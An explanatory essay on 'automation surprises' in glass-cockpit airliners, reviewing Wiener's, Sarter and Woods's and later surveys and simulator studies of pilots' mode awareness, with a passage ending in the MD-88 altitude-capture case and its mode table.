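# Automation surprises: knowing what an automated system is doing and what it will do next

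## What does a supervisor need to know about an automated system?

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor did expect. The idea grew out of research on airline pilots. In the 1980s manufacturers began to sell jets whose computers could fly most of a route, and researchers found that experienced pilots sometimes lost track of what those computers were doing, often when every component was working properly. The research is part of human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and has since expanded to other workplaces, including operating theatres. People who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, are in a similar position.

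Cockpit automation is a good place to begin because it is comparatively simple. Its computers follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, so they were hard to predict for reasons other than machine learning.

### Flying by instruction

A pilot flying by hand moves the controls and feels the aircraft respond. In a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials, the pilot spends much of the flight instructing the automation and watching it carry out the instructions. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a NASA report that collects their studies of airline crews, describes pilots as managers of systems who step in only when something needs changing or when a situation arises that nobody had planned for. This is called supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a machine that carries out the task. According to Earl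 Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, pilots now do less physical work and more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring.

This research centres on the flight management system, a set of computers that, among other jobs, steers the aircraft along a planned path. Sarter and Woods studied the version in the Boeing 737-300. A pilot types the route into a keyboard unit as a sequence of targets, and the computer then flies from one to the next by itself. This suits a long cruise. Near an airport, where air traffic controllers may order a turn or a change of height at short notice, the pilot can instead dial a single target (a heading, an altitude, an airspeed or a rate of climb or descent) into a separate panel and switch on the function that pursues it. To check what the system is doing, the crew has to look in several places. A map screen shows the route, the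 panel shows the dialled targets, and a group of short labels on another instrument shows which functions are active or standing by.

Each of those functions is a mode, a setting that determines how the system behaves and what it does with a given input. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, for example, pilots enter a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees are very different instructions, but they look almost alike on that display, and only the mode determines which one the aircraft will follow.

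There are also many modes. The crews in these studies had at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation. The active mode may not be the one the pilot last selected, because the system can change modes with no instruction immediately beforehand, which is called an indirect mode change. For example, when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches to a mode that holds that altitude. If the pilot has asked for a climb or descent so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system drops the requested rate and changes to another mode to protect the aircraft.

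Psychologists had already studied mode errors in simpler devices such as word processors, where a user does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. A word processor waits for its user, so the mistake has no effect until the user acts. But a pilot who is wrong about an aircraft's mode can get into trouble by doing nothing, because the system may be working through a long sequence of steps that somebody should have stopped. Sarter and Woods therefore thought the idea of mode error was too narrow and added mode awareness, the supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems". A supervisor who can read the current mode label but doesn't know when the mode will change lacks a good part of this awareness. Sarter and Woods (1995) argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that a person with many modes to choose from has to know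 more about the system to choose well, and then has to keep track of what the chosen mode is doing.

Besides watching an automated system, a pilot needs a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves that helps explain and predict what it does. A pilot with a good model of the automatic descent can picture roughly where the computer will start the descent and how steep it will be. Some of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods surveyed could not picture the path because the cockpit did not show them the calculation behind it. Someone who can describe a system correctly can still have difficulty applying that knowledge. Sarter and Woods observed trainees who could correctly describe how the automatic throttles behave in a normal take-off but had difficulty applying the same facts to an aborted one.

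### Three questions, and several more

Between 1986 and 1989 Earl Wiener followed Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines, and he published the results in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989). The pilots were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Sarter and Woods quote Wiener's summary of the problem, that the questions crews most commonly asked in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" His "most commonly" may not rest on a count, but later writers on automation have kept using the summary.

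One incident from Sarter and Woods's survey of 737-300 pilots shows how the questions arise. A crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer, and nobody changed the entry when air traffic control had them level off at 29,000 feet. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent was due to begin, it did not descend, although the autopilot, automatic throttles and automatic descent mode were all engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The rapid descent set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to its limit.

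Sarter and Woods grouped the difficulties they collected under Wiener's questions. Pilots who could not keep track of which targets were active did not know what the system was doing. Pilots who met a mode change they had not asked for wanted to know why it had happened. On the remaining question, Sarter and Woods argued that a pilot who has difficulty monitoring and understanding the system will also have difficulty predicting what it will do. This is a reasonable inference from pilots' reports and observations of crews in training, but that work did not measure monitoring, understanding and prediction separately. The missed descent fits the argument well. By then the planned path was far below the aircraft, and the descent mode is designed to fly that path. A crew that understood both facts could have foreseen the plunge.

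Sarter and Woods added a fourth question to Wiener's three: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Woods and Sarter (1998) extended the list again in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on a decade of such studies, by paraphrasing what pilots and instructors had told them. The new list includes "How did I get into this mode?" and versions of Wiener's three questions, but also remarks of a different sort. One pilot knows there is some way to get the machine to do what he wants but can't find it. Another asks how to stop it. A third wishes it wouldn't interrupt while he is busy, and a fourth complains that changes creep in unless you stare at the machine.

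These additions make the supervisor's needs wider than Wiener's line suggests. A pilot can know what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, and still not know how to make it stop. In several of the reports Sarter and Woods collected, crews on final approach received an order to turn away and level off, but could not get the system out of its approach mode. One crew tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and finally switched everything off. The crews had trouble controlling the system, and prediction would have helped only in the sense that a pilot who knew beforehand how to leave the mode would not have been stuck in it.

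### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers already had a broader term, situation awareness, for knowing what is going on. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Mica Endsley defines it in three levels. Level 1 is perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, and level 3 is projection, or anticipating their status in the near future. She dates the definition to 1988, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces its formal statement to a paper she published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995.

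Wiener's questions fit these levels fairly naturally. Answering "What will it do next?" requires projection, and answering "Why did it do that?" requires comprehension. "What is it doing?" requires both perception and comprehension, because the labels and numbers in a cockpit are what Sarter and Woods call a kind of raw data that a pilot must interpret. In the missed descent, every instrument was readable, but the crew had to combine the steady altitude, the engaged descent mode and the passed starting point to see that the aircraft was not doing what its mode seemed to indicate. Endsley makes a similar distinction. Before the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, the crew spent several minutes trying to understand what the automation was doing after it had turned them off course, and she classifies this as a loss of comprehension.

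A supervisor can also know what the machine is doing without knowing why. Other pilots told Sarter and Woods about aircraft that flew past the start of the descent for a different reason. The crew had forgotten to dial a lower altitude into the panel, and the panel overrides the typed route. The two cases look the same to the pilot because the aircraft stays level and slows down in both. But they need different remedies, and the aircraft will respond differently once the crew applies them.

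Endsley's account also gives a reason to expect the link Sarter and Woods draw between understanding and projecting. In her account, a pilot uses the same mental model to direct attention, interpret what they notice, and forecast what will happen, so if the model is wrong, both the understanding and the forecast suffer. But a pilot can have either one without the other. Pilots in transition training learned what Sarter and Woods call recipes, fixed sequences of inputs that reliably produce a known result. As long as the flight stays routine, a pilot with a recipe can say what the aircraft will do next without knowing why. A pilot who understands the present perfectly may still be unable to say what comes next, because what the automation does depends on future events, such as the next instruction from a controller or a change in the wind. Sarter and Woods raise this difficulty when they consider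 displays that would show the system's future behaviour. A supervisor can hope to have conditional forecasts, such as "if the controller levels us off early, the automation will do this".

### Where the questions and the levels part company

Endsley's levels apply to the whole situation, while Wiener's questions are about the machine. Her list of what a pilot must be aware of has dozens of items, including position, terrain, other aircraft, weather, icing, fuel, the time left on that fuel and the assigned runway. Flight modes and automation take up one line. Mode awareness is therefore only part of situation awareness, and a pilot could answer all of Wiener's questions correctly without knowing about a nearby mountain. The Cali crew eventually noticed that the computer had taken them the wrong way and turned back towards their course, but they kept descending, and Endsley finds no indication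 that they knew how close the terrain was.

The reverse also happens. Before the missed descent, the crew presumably knew their position, altitude and destination, but they were unaware of one number in a computer.

Endsley's definition also fits these questions poorly because it runs from the present into the near future, while "Why did it do that?" is about the past, and "how in the world did we get into that mode?" even more clearly so. A pilot who asks either question wants to know what input or flight condition set off the change, and when. Comprehension of the current situation can include that history but doesn't have to, and a crew can recover from a surprise by switching to a simpler mode without finding out what caused it. But if the condition that triggered the change is still present, the system may well make the same change again, and the crew will have no reason to expect it.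 Elsewhere in the same NASA report, Sarter and Woods give Wiener's middle question as "why is it doing that?", which is closer to Endsley's second level.

Sarter and Woods were wary of the term "situation awareness". They considered it a name for a variety of mental activities, and thought researchers would learn more from studying those activities than from searching for an agreed definition. The levels of situation awareness help sort out what a supervisor needs to know mainly because they distinguish between seeing a label, understanding it, and knowing what will follow.

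### A surprise is not a malfunction

Woods and Sarter define automation surprises as situations in which crews are surprised by actions that the automatic flight system takes or does not take. In their account, the problem starts with a mistaken input or an indirect mode change, which leaves the crew with a wrong understanding of what the system is set up to do. The crew can remain unaware of this for some time, until the aircraft does something they can see, such as flying through an altitude at which it should have levelled off. In the missed descent, the misunderstanding began when the crew levelled off at 29,000 feet, and they discovered it only at the end of the cruise. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally notice the aircraft's unexpected behaviour before they notice anything on the displays, and by then there may be little time left to recover.

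A malfunction is a component's failure to work as its designers intended. Malfunctions can cause surprises, and some of the surveyed pilots said that after a partial failure of the flight management system they could not tell which parts were still working. But a malfunction need not cause a surprise about the automation if the crew learns of it at once and knows what the remaining equipment will do. Cockpit automation was awkward for accident investigators and designers because it could surprise crews without malfunctioning. Wiener noted that the equipment worked "as advertised" and with high reliability. When the aircraft flew past its descent point, the computer was working from a cruising altitude that the crew had typed.

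Whether an automated system surprises its users depends on what they expect of it, so the same behaviour can startle a new pilot but not an experienced one. When Woods and Sarter confronted designers with automation surprises, the designers tended to answer that the system had "performed as designed", or that it was logical to them and some other people just did not understand it. Gaps in pilots' mental models were part of the trouble, and better training closes some of them. But a system can meet its specification and still surprise its users, so checking the software against the specification will not reveal these surprises. Finding them requires asking pilots what they expected, or watching in a simulator where their expectations fail.

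## How often were trained pilots surprised, and by what?

Wiener had volunteer Boeing 757 pilots rate 36 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", in two rounds in 1986 and 1987. Sarter and Woods reproduce his charts, in which about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that things still happened in the automation that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots had finished training and were flying passengers, so beginners' confusion doesn't explain the result.

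The 55% doesn't show how often the automation surprised pilots, because a pilot surprised once a year could give the same answer as one surprised every week. It also doesn't show what surprised them.

To collect examples of surprises, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied, about 15%. The respondents averaged 7,714 flight hours, including 944 on this aircraft. They rated the same two statements, reworded for the 737, and then described as many surprises as they could, along with any modes they did not understand.

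About two-thirds of the pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods regard this as basically a replication of Wiener's results. The figure for surprises is similar to Wiener's, but the figure for modes is more than double his. Inexperience probably explains part of that difference. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before, 72% agreed that the automation surprised them and 54% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Among the 19 who had, the figures were 42% and 11%.

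The automation had surprised two-thirds of the 135 pilots who replied, but that share may not hold for their colleagues. Pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, and nobody knows how the other 752 would have answered. If the automation had never surprised any of those 752, the true share at that airline would be about one pilot in ten, though that is surely too low.

### What the 737 pilots reported

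The incident descriptions are more useful than the ratings because each describes a particular thing the system did. Data entry accounted for 54 reports. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry, most often an altitude restriction during the approach. Pilots who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help them find the right one. This often happened under time pressure and sometimes contributed to the crew violating an altitude limit. Much of this was specific to one airline's software at the time, so the number of data entry reports probably doesn't generalize to other fleets.

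Vertical navigation, the set of modes that flies planned climbs and descents, drew more reports than any other subject when Sarter and Woods combined its variants. Its logic and calculations alone drew 38 reports. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Four pilots described its movements as surprisingly abrupt. In the remaining nine reports, the aircraft did not start its descent where it should have.

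Sarter and Woods illustrate these nine with the missed descent described in the previous section. The indications a pilot would ordinarily check all pointed to a descent, and only the old cruising altitude still in the computer pointed the other way. Other pilots in the survey said they could see dialled targets at once on the panel, while typed targets were sometimes "hidden" among the computer's pages. The uncorrected altitude surprised the crew twice, first when the aircraft did not descend and again when it did too much.

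A similar problem occurred with speeds, where part of the system kept using the old plan after the crew had changed it. Nine reports concerned entries on one computer page that did not carry over to related pages. In a frequent example, the pilot lowers the cruising speed on the cruise page, but the descent page keeps the speed from the original plan. If that older speed is higher, the aircraft accelerates at the descent point, just when the pilot expects it to slow down.

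Another 28 reports were about indirect mode changes, most often the one that protects the aircraft's speed after a pilot has asked for too steep a climb or descent. The aircraft's vertical speed could then change dramatically without any action by the crew, and pilots found such changes hard to track on the displays. Smaller groups of reports were about keeping track of which target was active (10), choosing among too many ways to do the same job (10), and features that pilots rarely used and did not consider critical (14).

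These numbers count complaints, and they can't be turned into rates without a count of uneventful flights. Most of the surprises involved particular interactions (an old entry, one target overriding another, one mode replacing another). Few involved broken equipment, and three reports concerned partial failures.

### Watching crews learn

A questionnaire can collect only what pilots noticed and remembered. Sarter therefore also observed experienced airline pilots as they trained to fly the 737-300. She watched ten crews in 15 three-hour simulator sessions, each covering a flight from cockpit set-up to landing. The later of the six scenarios included system failures. She recorded what the crews did with the flight management system and any errors they made, and listened to their discussions with the instructor. Instructors often interrupt these sessions to ask and answer questions, so an observer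 can hear whether a pilot understands an input or is just following memorized steps.

Pilots learned the basics quickly, and nearly all their trouble with data formats or finding the right page came in the early scenarios. In the later ones, their errors and questions were about how the parts of the system work together, such as what conditions a mode needs before it will engage, how to get out of it, and which of several methods to use. They also had trouble keeping track of indirect mode changes. For example, if a controller clears a pilot to climb after an automatic level-off, the pilot has to engage a climb mode again.

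Most of the crews paired a pilot who had flown a glass cockpit with one who had not. The pilot with glass-cockpit experience often had to wait while the other went over the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the training. Some pilots may therefore have finished training with gaps in their knowledge that neither they nor their instructors had noticed.

Ten crews are too few to give meaningful percentages, but the problems that persisted late in training were the same kinds that line pilots had described in the survey. Sarter observed these problems directly rather than relying on anyone's memory.

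### Twenty pilots on one simulated flight

Most flights never produce the awkward situations in these reports, so neither study could show how many pilots would cope with one. For their next study, Sarter and Woods designed a flight full of them. Twenty airline pilots flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, one at a time, in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were about to finish their simulator training. An instructor acted as both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, took notes and introduced failures.

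The experimenters based each test in the flight on a type of problem from the earlier studies. Some tests required the pilot to act. For others, the experimenters waited for a quiet stretch and asked what the system would do next, or what the pilot would do if something went wrong.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. On seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots showed deficiencies. The table gives details for most of those seven. Path descent and speed descent are two versions of the automatic descent, and pilots use the go-around mode to abandon a landing and climb away.

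| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who got it right (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Predict the two most important mode labels during the take-off run | 5 |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 |
| Say how the system controls speed in a path descent | 9 |
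| Say how the system controls speed in a speed descent | 8 |
| Say where a path descent ends | 12 |
| Say where a speed descent ends | 9 |

A gap in understanding could lead a pilot to mishandle an aborted take-off. During the take-off run, the automatic throttles push the thrust levers forward to take-off power, and the pilot can reposition them freely only from 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttles, the levers will advance again. Sixteen pilots described the usual procedure of pulling the throttles back, reversing the thrust and braking, but left out the disconnection. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three realised they had missed it, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Four pilots got it right immediately, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and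 did not know what would happen otherwise.

Predicting the mode labels tested projection. Nine pilots expected only the label for take-off power, three expected only the label that appears at 64 knots, and three could not predict either. Only one of the 20 could give the entire sequence. The experienced pilots had presumably seen this sequence on hundreds of take-offs. A pilot can recognise a label without being able to recite it beforehand, so the test may have been harder than the job. But a pilot who doesn't know which label should come next will have trouble noticing that it hasn't appeared.

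The approach mode follows radio beams that lead the aircraft to the runway. The experimenters asked the pilots how they would leave this mode if a controller ordered a different heading and altitude to avoid other traffic. Seven pilots knew no way to do it. Another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button again. In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say that 14 pilots suggested an ineffective method, which would agree with these figures if the seven who knew no working method had also proposed something. A pilot trying to avoid a collision does not have time to try several methods that don't work.

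The experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that sets the angle of descent, when the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet. A failure at this height makes the glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappear from the main instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, even though they were looking straight at that instrument. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely. About 54% of the pilots correctly described the consequences of the failure, and 15% knew how they would differ below 1,500 feet. These percentages fit a group of 13 better than the full group of 20, so perhaps not all the pilots answered.

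Most of these tests measured knowledge, but one produced automation surprises in the strict sense. The approach mode will not start a descent until the pilot has dialled a lower altitude into the panel. Eight of the 20 pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the mode without doing this and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. That is a high proportion for an hour's flying, but the flight was designed to provoke such mistakes, so the result does not show how often they happen on an ordinary trip.

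Experience helped in some respects. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would pursue it, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. None of the trainees could say what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb, and neither could five of the experienced pilots. However, Sarter and Woods report no major difference between the groups on the tasks in the table. Most of the experienced pilots did not know how to abort a take-off at low speed, even after around 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, presumably because they had never had to do it.

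Many of the pilots may not have known about these gaps. One said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more severe ones, than earlier surveys had led them to expect, and they suggest that pilots are overconfident about their understanding of the system. The comparison is rough because the surveys and the experiment used different pilots and questions. But overconfidence is plausible, because pilots can work around the parts they don't understand by sticking to a few familiar methods, and situations that would expose the gaps are rare.

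Pilots quickly come to feel comfortable in a new aircraft, but feeling comfortable is poor evidence of understanding it. Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed pilots at Continental Airlines who were moving to the Boeing 757, in a study published in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999). Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three rounds of questionnaires. In the last round, about a year after they had started flying the 757 on the airline's routes, 97% said they felt comfortable in it. Almost half said this had taken two months or less.

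### Why the agreement between methods matters

The survey, the training observations and the simulator experiment each have a weakness that could by itself have produced the findings. The survey depended on pilots' memories and on who chose to reply. The training observations covered people who were still learning. The simulator experiment had only 20 pilots, and its designers chose situations for their difficulty. Before these studies, researchers mostly relied on pilots' opinions and on reports to the US aviation incident database, which covered only events serious enough to threaten safety.

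The three methods have different weaknesses, though. Aggrieved pilots may be more likely to return questionnaires, but that can't explain why crews in training had trouble leaving the approach mode. Inexperience can't explain it either, because line pilots with about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits had the same trouble in the simulator. Since the same difficulties appeared under all three methods, they most likely come from the aircraft and the way pilots learn to use it.

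However, the three studies are not fully independent. The same two researchers carried them out, always on the 737-300, and based the simulator flight on problems they had already found. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal an entirely new kind of difficulty, though it could have failed to reproduce the old ones.

In autumn 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey with Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large American airline (*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*). They sent 2,909 questionnaires and got 575 back, just under 20%. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the average response to the statement about surprises was 3.37, slightly lower than among Wiener's pilots. The average for the statement about not understanding modes was 2.48, but the pilots were strongly divided on it.

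The pilots in this survey had typically spent more than twice as long on the aircraft as Wiener's had, so longer experience had not removed the surprises. It did seem to reduce them, because pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to agree that the automation surprised them. Total flying hours had no such relationship with surprise. However, Hutchins and colleagues compared different pilots at one point in time, so they could not observe anyone improving, and pilots who disliked automation may have moved to other aircraft. They also labelled one set of attitudes "magic", after a word pilots used for the automation. Pilots with these attitudes tended to agree that automation kept them ahead of the aircraft, but also that it surprised them and had modes they did not understand.

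### Newer aircraft and the yearly rate

The Airbus A320 gave its computers more autonomy and authority than early glass cockpits such as the 737-300 and 757, which shared a similar approach to automation. A 1997 survey of A320 pilots therefore covered the automation surprises they had experienced and how they monitored the system. In a full simulation of A320 flights that followed, Sarter and Woods (2000, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*) found that mode errors and surprises still occurred. The aircraft also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. They suggest that this may be because the system acts more independently and its parts affect one another more.

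The most direct estimate of how often pilots are surprised comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It estimates an average of three surprises a year for each pilot. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, and de Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has an occurrence serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts conclude that surprises reflect the complexity of the system and its interface rather than cognitive errors by pilots. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), another field survey, compares two explanations of such events.

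This figure is more credible than one based on volunteers because the Dutch sample was designed to be representative, but it still depends on what pilots remember and what they count as a surprise. The pilots whom Hutchins and colleagues surveyed flew about 530 hours a year on their aircraft. If the Dutch pilots flew about as much, three surprises a year would mean roughly one every 180 hours. An airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, though some events would be counted twice because they surprised both pilots.

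The yearly rate in the Dutch survey is compatible with the much worse results in the simulator, because the survey measured how often something surprised a pilot, while the experiment measured how many pilots had gaps in their understanding. A pilot can spend an entire career misunderstanding how the automatic throttles behave without ever aborting a take-off below 64 knots. Woods and Sarter describe the relationship as a "funnel" of evidence. Simulations that force crews to deal with difficult situations show many problems between crews and automation. The same problems occur occasionally in everyday flying, mostly with no significant consequences, but in a few cases they contribute to near misses or accidents.

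### How crews found out

Woods and Sarter observe that crews usually notice a problem from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays. The missed descents fit this observation, as do the eight simulator pilots who discovered their mistake only when the aircraft failed to descend. The glideslope failure in the simulator also supports it, since some pilots overlooked a change on the instrument they were watching. Woods and Sarter qualify the claim with "it seems", and their studies did not systematically time when each crew first noticed something wrong.

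Hutchins and colleagues added a statement to Wiener's list, that the pilot always checks the display of mode labels to find out which mode is engaged. Pilots agreed moderately, with an average response of 3.61. The researchers suspected that some pilots would report what they were supposed to do rather than what they did, and several wrote in the margin that they did not always look but knew they should. Checking the labels more often would help with only some of the surprises in these studies, because in cases like the missed descent, the right mode was engaged and its label was correct.

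Weak feedback of this kind is one of three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with surprises, along with automation that acts without an immediate instruction and gaps in pilots' mental models. The surveys also can't count pilots who are wrong about the automation but whose aircraft happens to do what they expect, because those pilots have no surprise to report. The displays gave few of them a reason to revise their beliefs, so there were probably far fewer surprises than misunderstandings. Sarter and Woods concluded from the glideslope test that making a symbol disappear may be a poor way to tell a pilot that something has failed.

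## Why does a rule-following machine surprise its supervisor?

Given the same entries in the same flight conditions, the automation in these studies would do the same thing every time, yet trained pilots still could not predict it. Woods and Sarter report that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

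Each condition can be harmless without the others. An autopilot levels off at its target altitude on nearly every flight without a new instruction, and this rarely surprises pilots because they expect it and can watch the altimeter settle. A gap in a pilot's knowledge has no effect on a flight that doesn't require that knowledge. If a machine moves only when someone tells it to, poor labels are a nuisance, but the user can take time to work out what they mean. Trouble comes when a poorly understood system changes what it is doing and the crew can't easily see the change.

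### Changes that nobody asked for

Some mode errors begin when a person changes the mode by accident. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes the captain of a DC-9 whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. The air was bumpy, and the crew did not notice the climb until an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

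An indirect mode change happens without the pilot selecting the new mode, even by accident. In the speed protection that 737-300 pilots reported most often, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. If a pilot sets a higher climb rate than the engines can sustain at the target airspeed, the autopilot pitches the nose up to achieve that rate, and the aircraft slows down. The system then switches to level change mode, which climbs at whatever rate is compatible with the speed.

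This rule is sensible because a slow climb is much better than a stall. But the pilot last asked for a particular rate of climb, and the aircraft is now doing something else. To anticipate the change, the pilot has to forecast the airspeed and know that the reversion exists and what triggers it. Many pilots in the simulator study lacked that knowledge.

Outside events can also change a mode. In December 2007, according to a report that Rosenkrans quotes, a Boeing 737-700 was turning to its assigned heading when it flew through the wake of another aircraft. The autopilot switched from a mode that follows the selected heading to one that follows the control wheel. Neither pilot recognised the change, and the aircraft had turned about 70 degrees past its heading when a controller corrected them.

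Indirect changes also mean that the same input can have different results at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner with a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle. Pilots can enter it in several ways, one of them indirect. Selecting a lower altitude triggers open descent only when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. This contributed to a crash in which the crew discovered the mode change only 10 seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the old target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one.

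When two pilots fly together, either can give the system instructions without the other's agreement, so the effect of one pilot's next input may depend on something the other did earlier. Sarter and Woods think this is hardest to follow when both pilots are experienced and have developed different ways of using the system.

### Wrong models, wrong data and missed labels

According to Trippe and Mauro's *Understanding Automation Surprise* (2015), a pilot predicts what the aircraft will do by combining a mental model of the automation with information about the present situation. If the prediction is wrong, either the model or the information was wrong. The missed descent could have come from wrong information alone, if the crew understood the descent mode but had forgotten the old cruising altitude.

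Trippe and Mauro examined 234 reports of surprises that airline crews had sent to the US aviation incident database in 2012. They could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of those it was a pilot's mistake in operating the automation. In 52% of these mistakes the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, in 20% they were coping with an equipment problem, and in the other 28% neither was involved. In many cases the automation did what the crew had programmed it to do, but the crew thought they had programmed something else. The percentages are rough because crews reported voluntarily and researchers classified the reports afterwards. Pilots probably didn't report most of the surprises they caught early.

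According to Trippe and Mauro, a pilot needs to know what each mode controls, where it gets its data about the aircraft, where it gets its targets, and what it will do when it reaches them, but does not need to know the engineering in detail. Rosenkrans cites a 2004 paper by Boeing researchers, which reported that a typical airliner has about 25 modes and that some pilots wrongly assumed all the vertical navigation modes take their target altitudes from the typed flight plan. A pilot who is wrong about where a mode gets its targets will predict the wrong level-off altitude, even after reading every label correctly.

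The labels change when the mode changes, and on newer displays a green box appears briefly around the new one, but the Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30–40% of these changes. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays showed each change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots still deviated significantly from their intended flight path.

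Pilots have many other things to look at, and the labels rarely change during most of a flight. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots do not monitor the labels continuously and don't need to. They have to predict when a change is due and look at the right label then. A pilot whose mental model leaves out a possible change will not look for it, and so will miss the feedback that would show the model is incomplete. The designers had also removed or weakened older cues, such as moving throttles and engine noise, that a pilot could notice while looking elsewhere.

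In 149 of Trippe and Mauro's 234 cases, the aircraft's position or speed changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. Crews caught an unexpected movement of the controls before such a change in only 21. Air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots in 63% of the cases where the aircraft went off course. These figures give firmer support to Woods and Sarter's impression that crews usually discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour.

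### The altitude capture that disappeared

All three conditions occurred together on one flight in an MD-88 simulator. The flight was part of a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described the case in 1995, and Rushby (2002) retells it and analyses the logic behind it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

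Four modes of the MD-88 autopilot matter here. Vertical speed mode climbs at a rate the pilot sets, airspeed mode climbs at whatever rate holds a set speed, and altitude hold mode stays at the present altitude. Neither climbing mode has an upper limit, so the pilot dials in a target altitude and arms a separate setting, altitude capture, to stop the climb there. The fourth mode, confusingly named altitude capture mode, levels the aircraft off smoothly. The autopilot enters this mode by itself when the aircraft gets close to the target with the setting armed. Entering the mode disarms the setting, since the capture is under way.

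The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed it as the limit for the climb, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The 5,000-foot limit was no longer armed. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, still climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold and switched off the automatic throttles, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

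Rushby compares this with a simple mental model in which the climbing mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture setting determines whether the climb has a limit. In this model, once the setting is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot turns it off. The table shows both throughout the flight.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture setting | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | What the simple model predicts |
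|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain dials 5,000 feet and a climb rate | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Captain selects airspeed mode | Airspeed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Altitude capture | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

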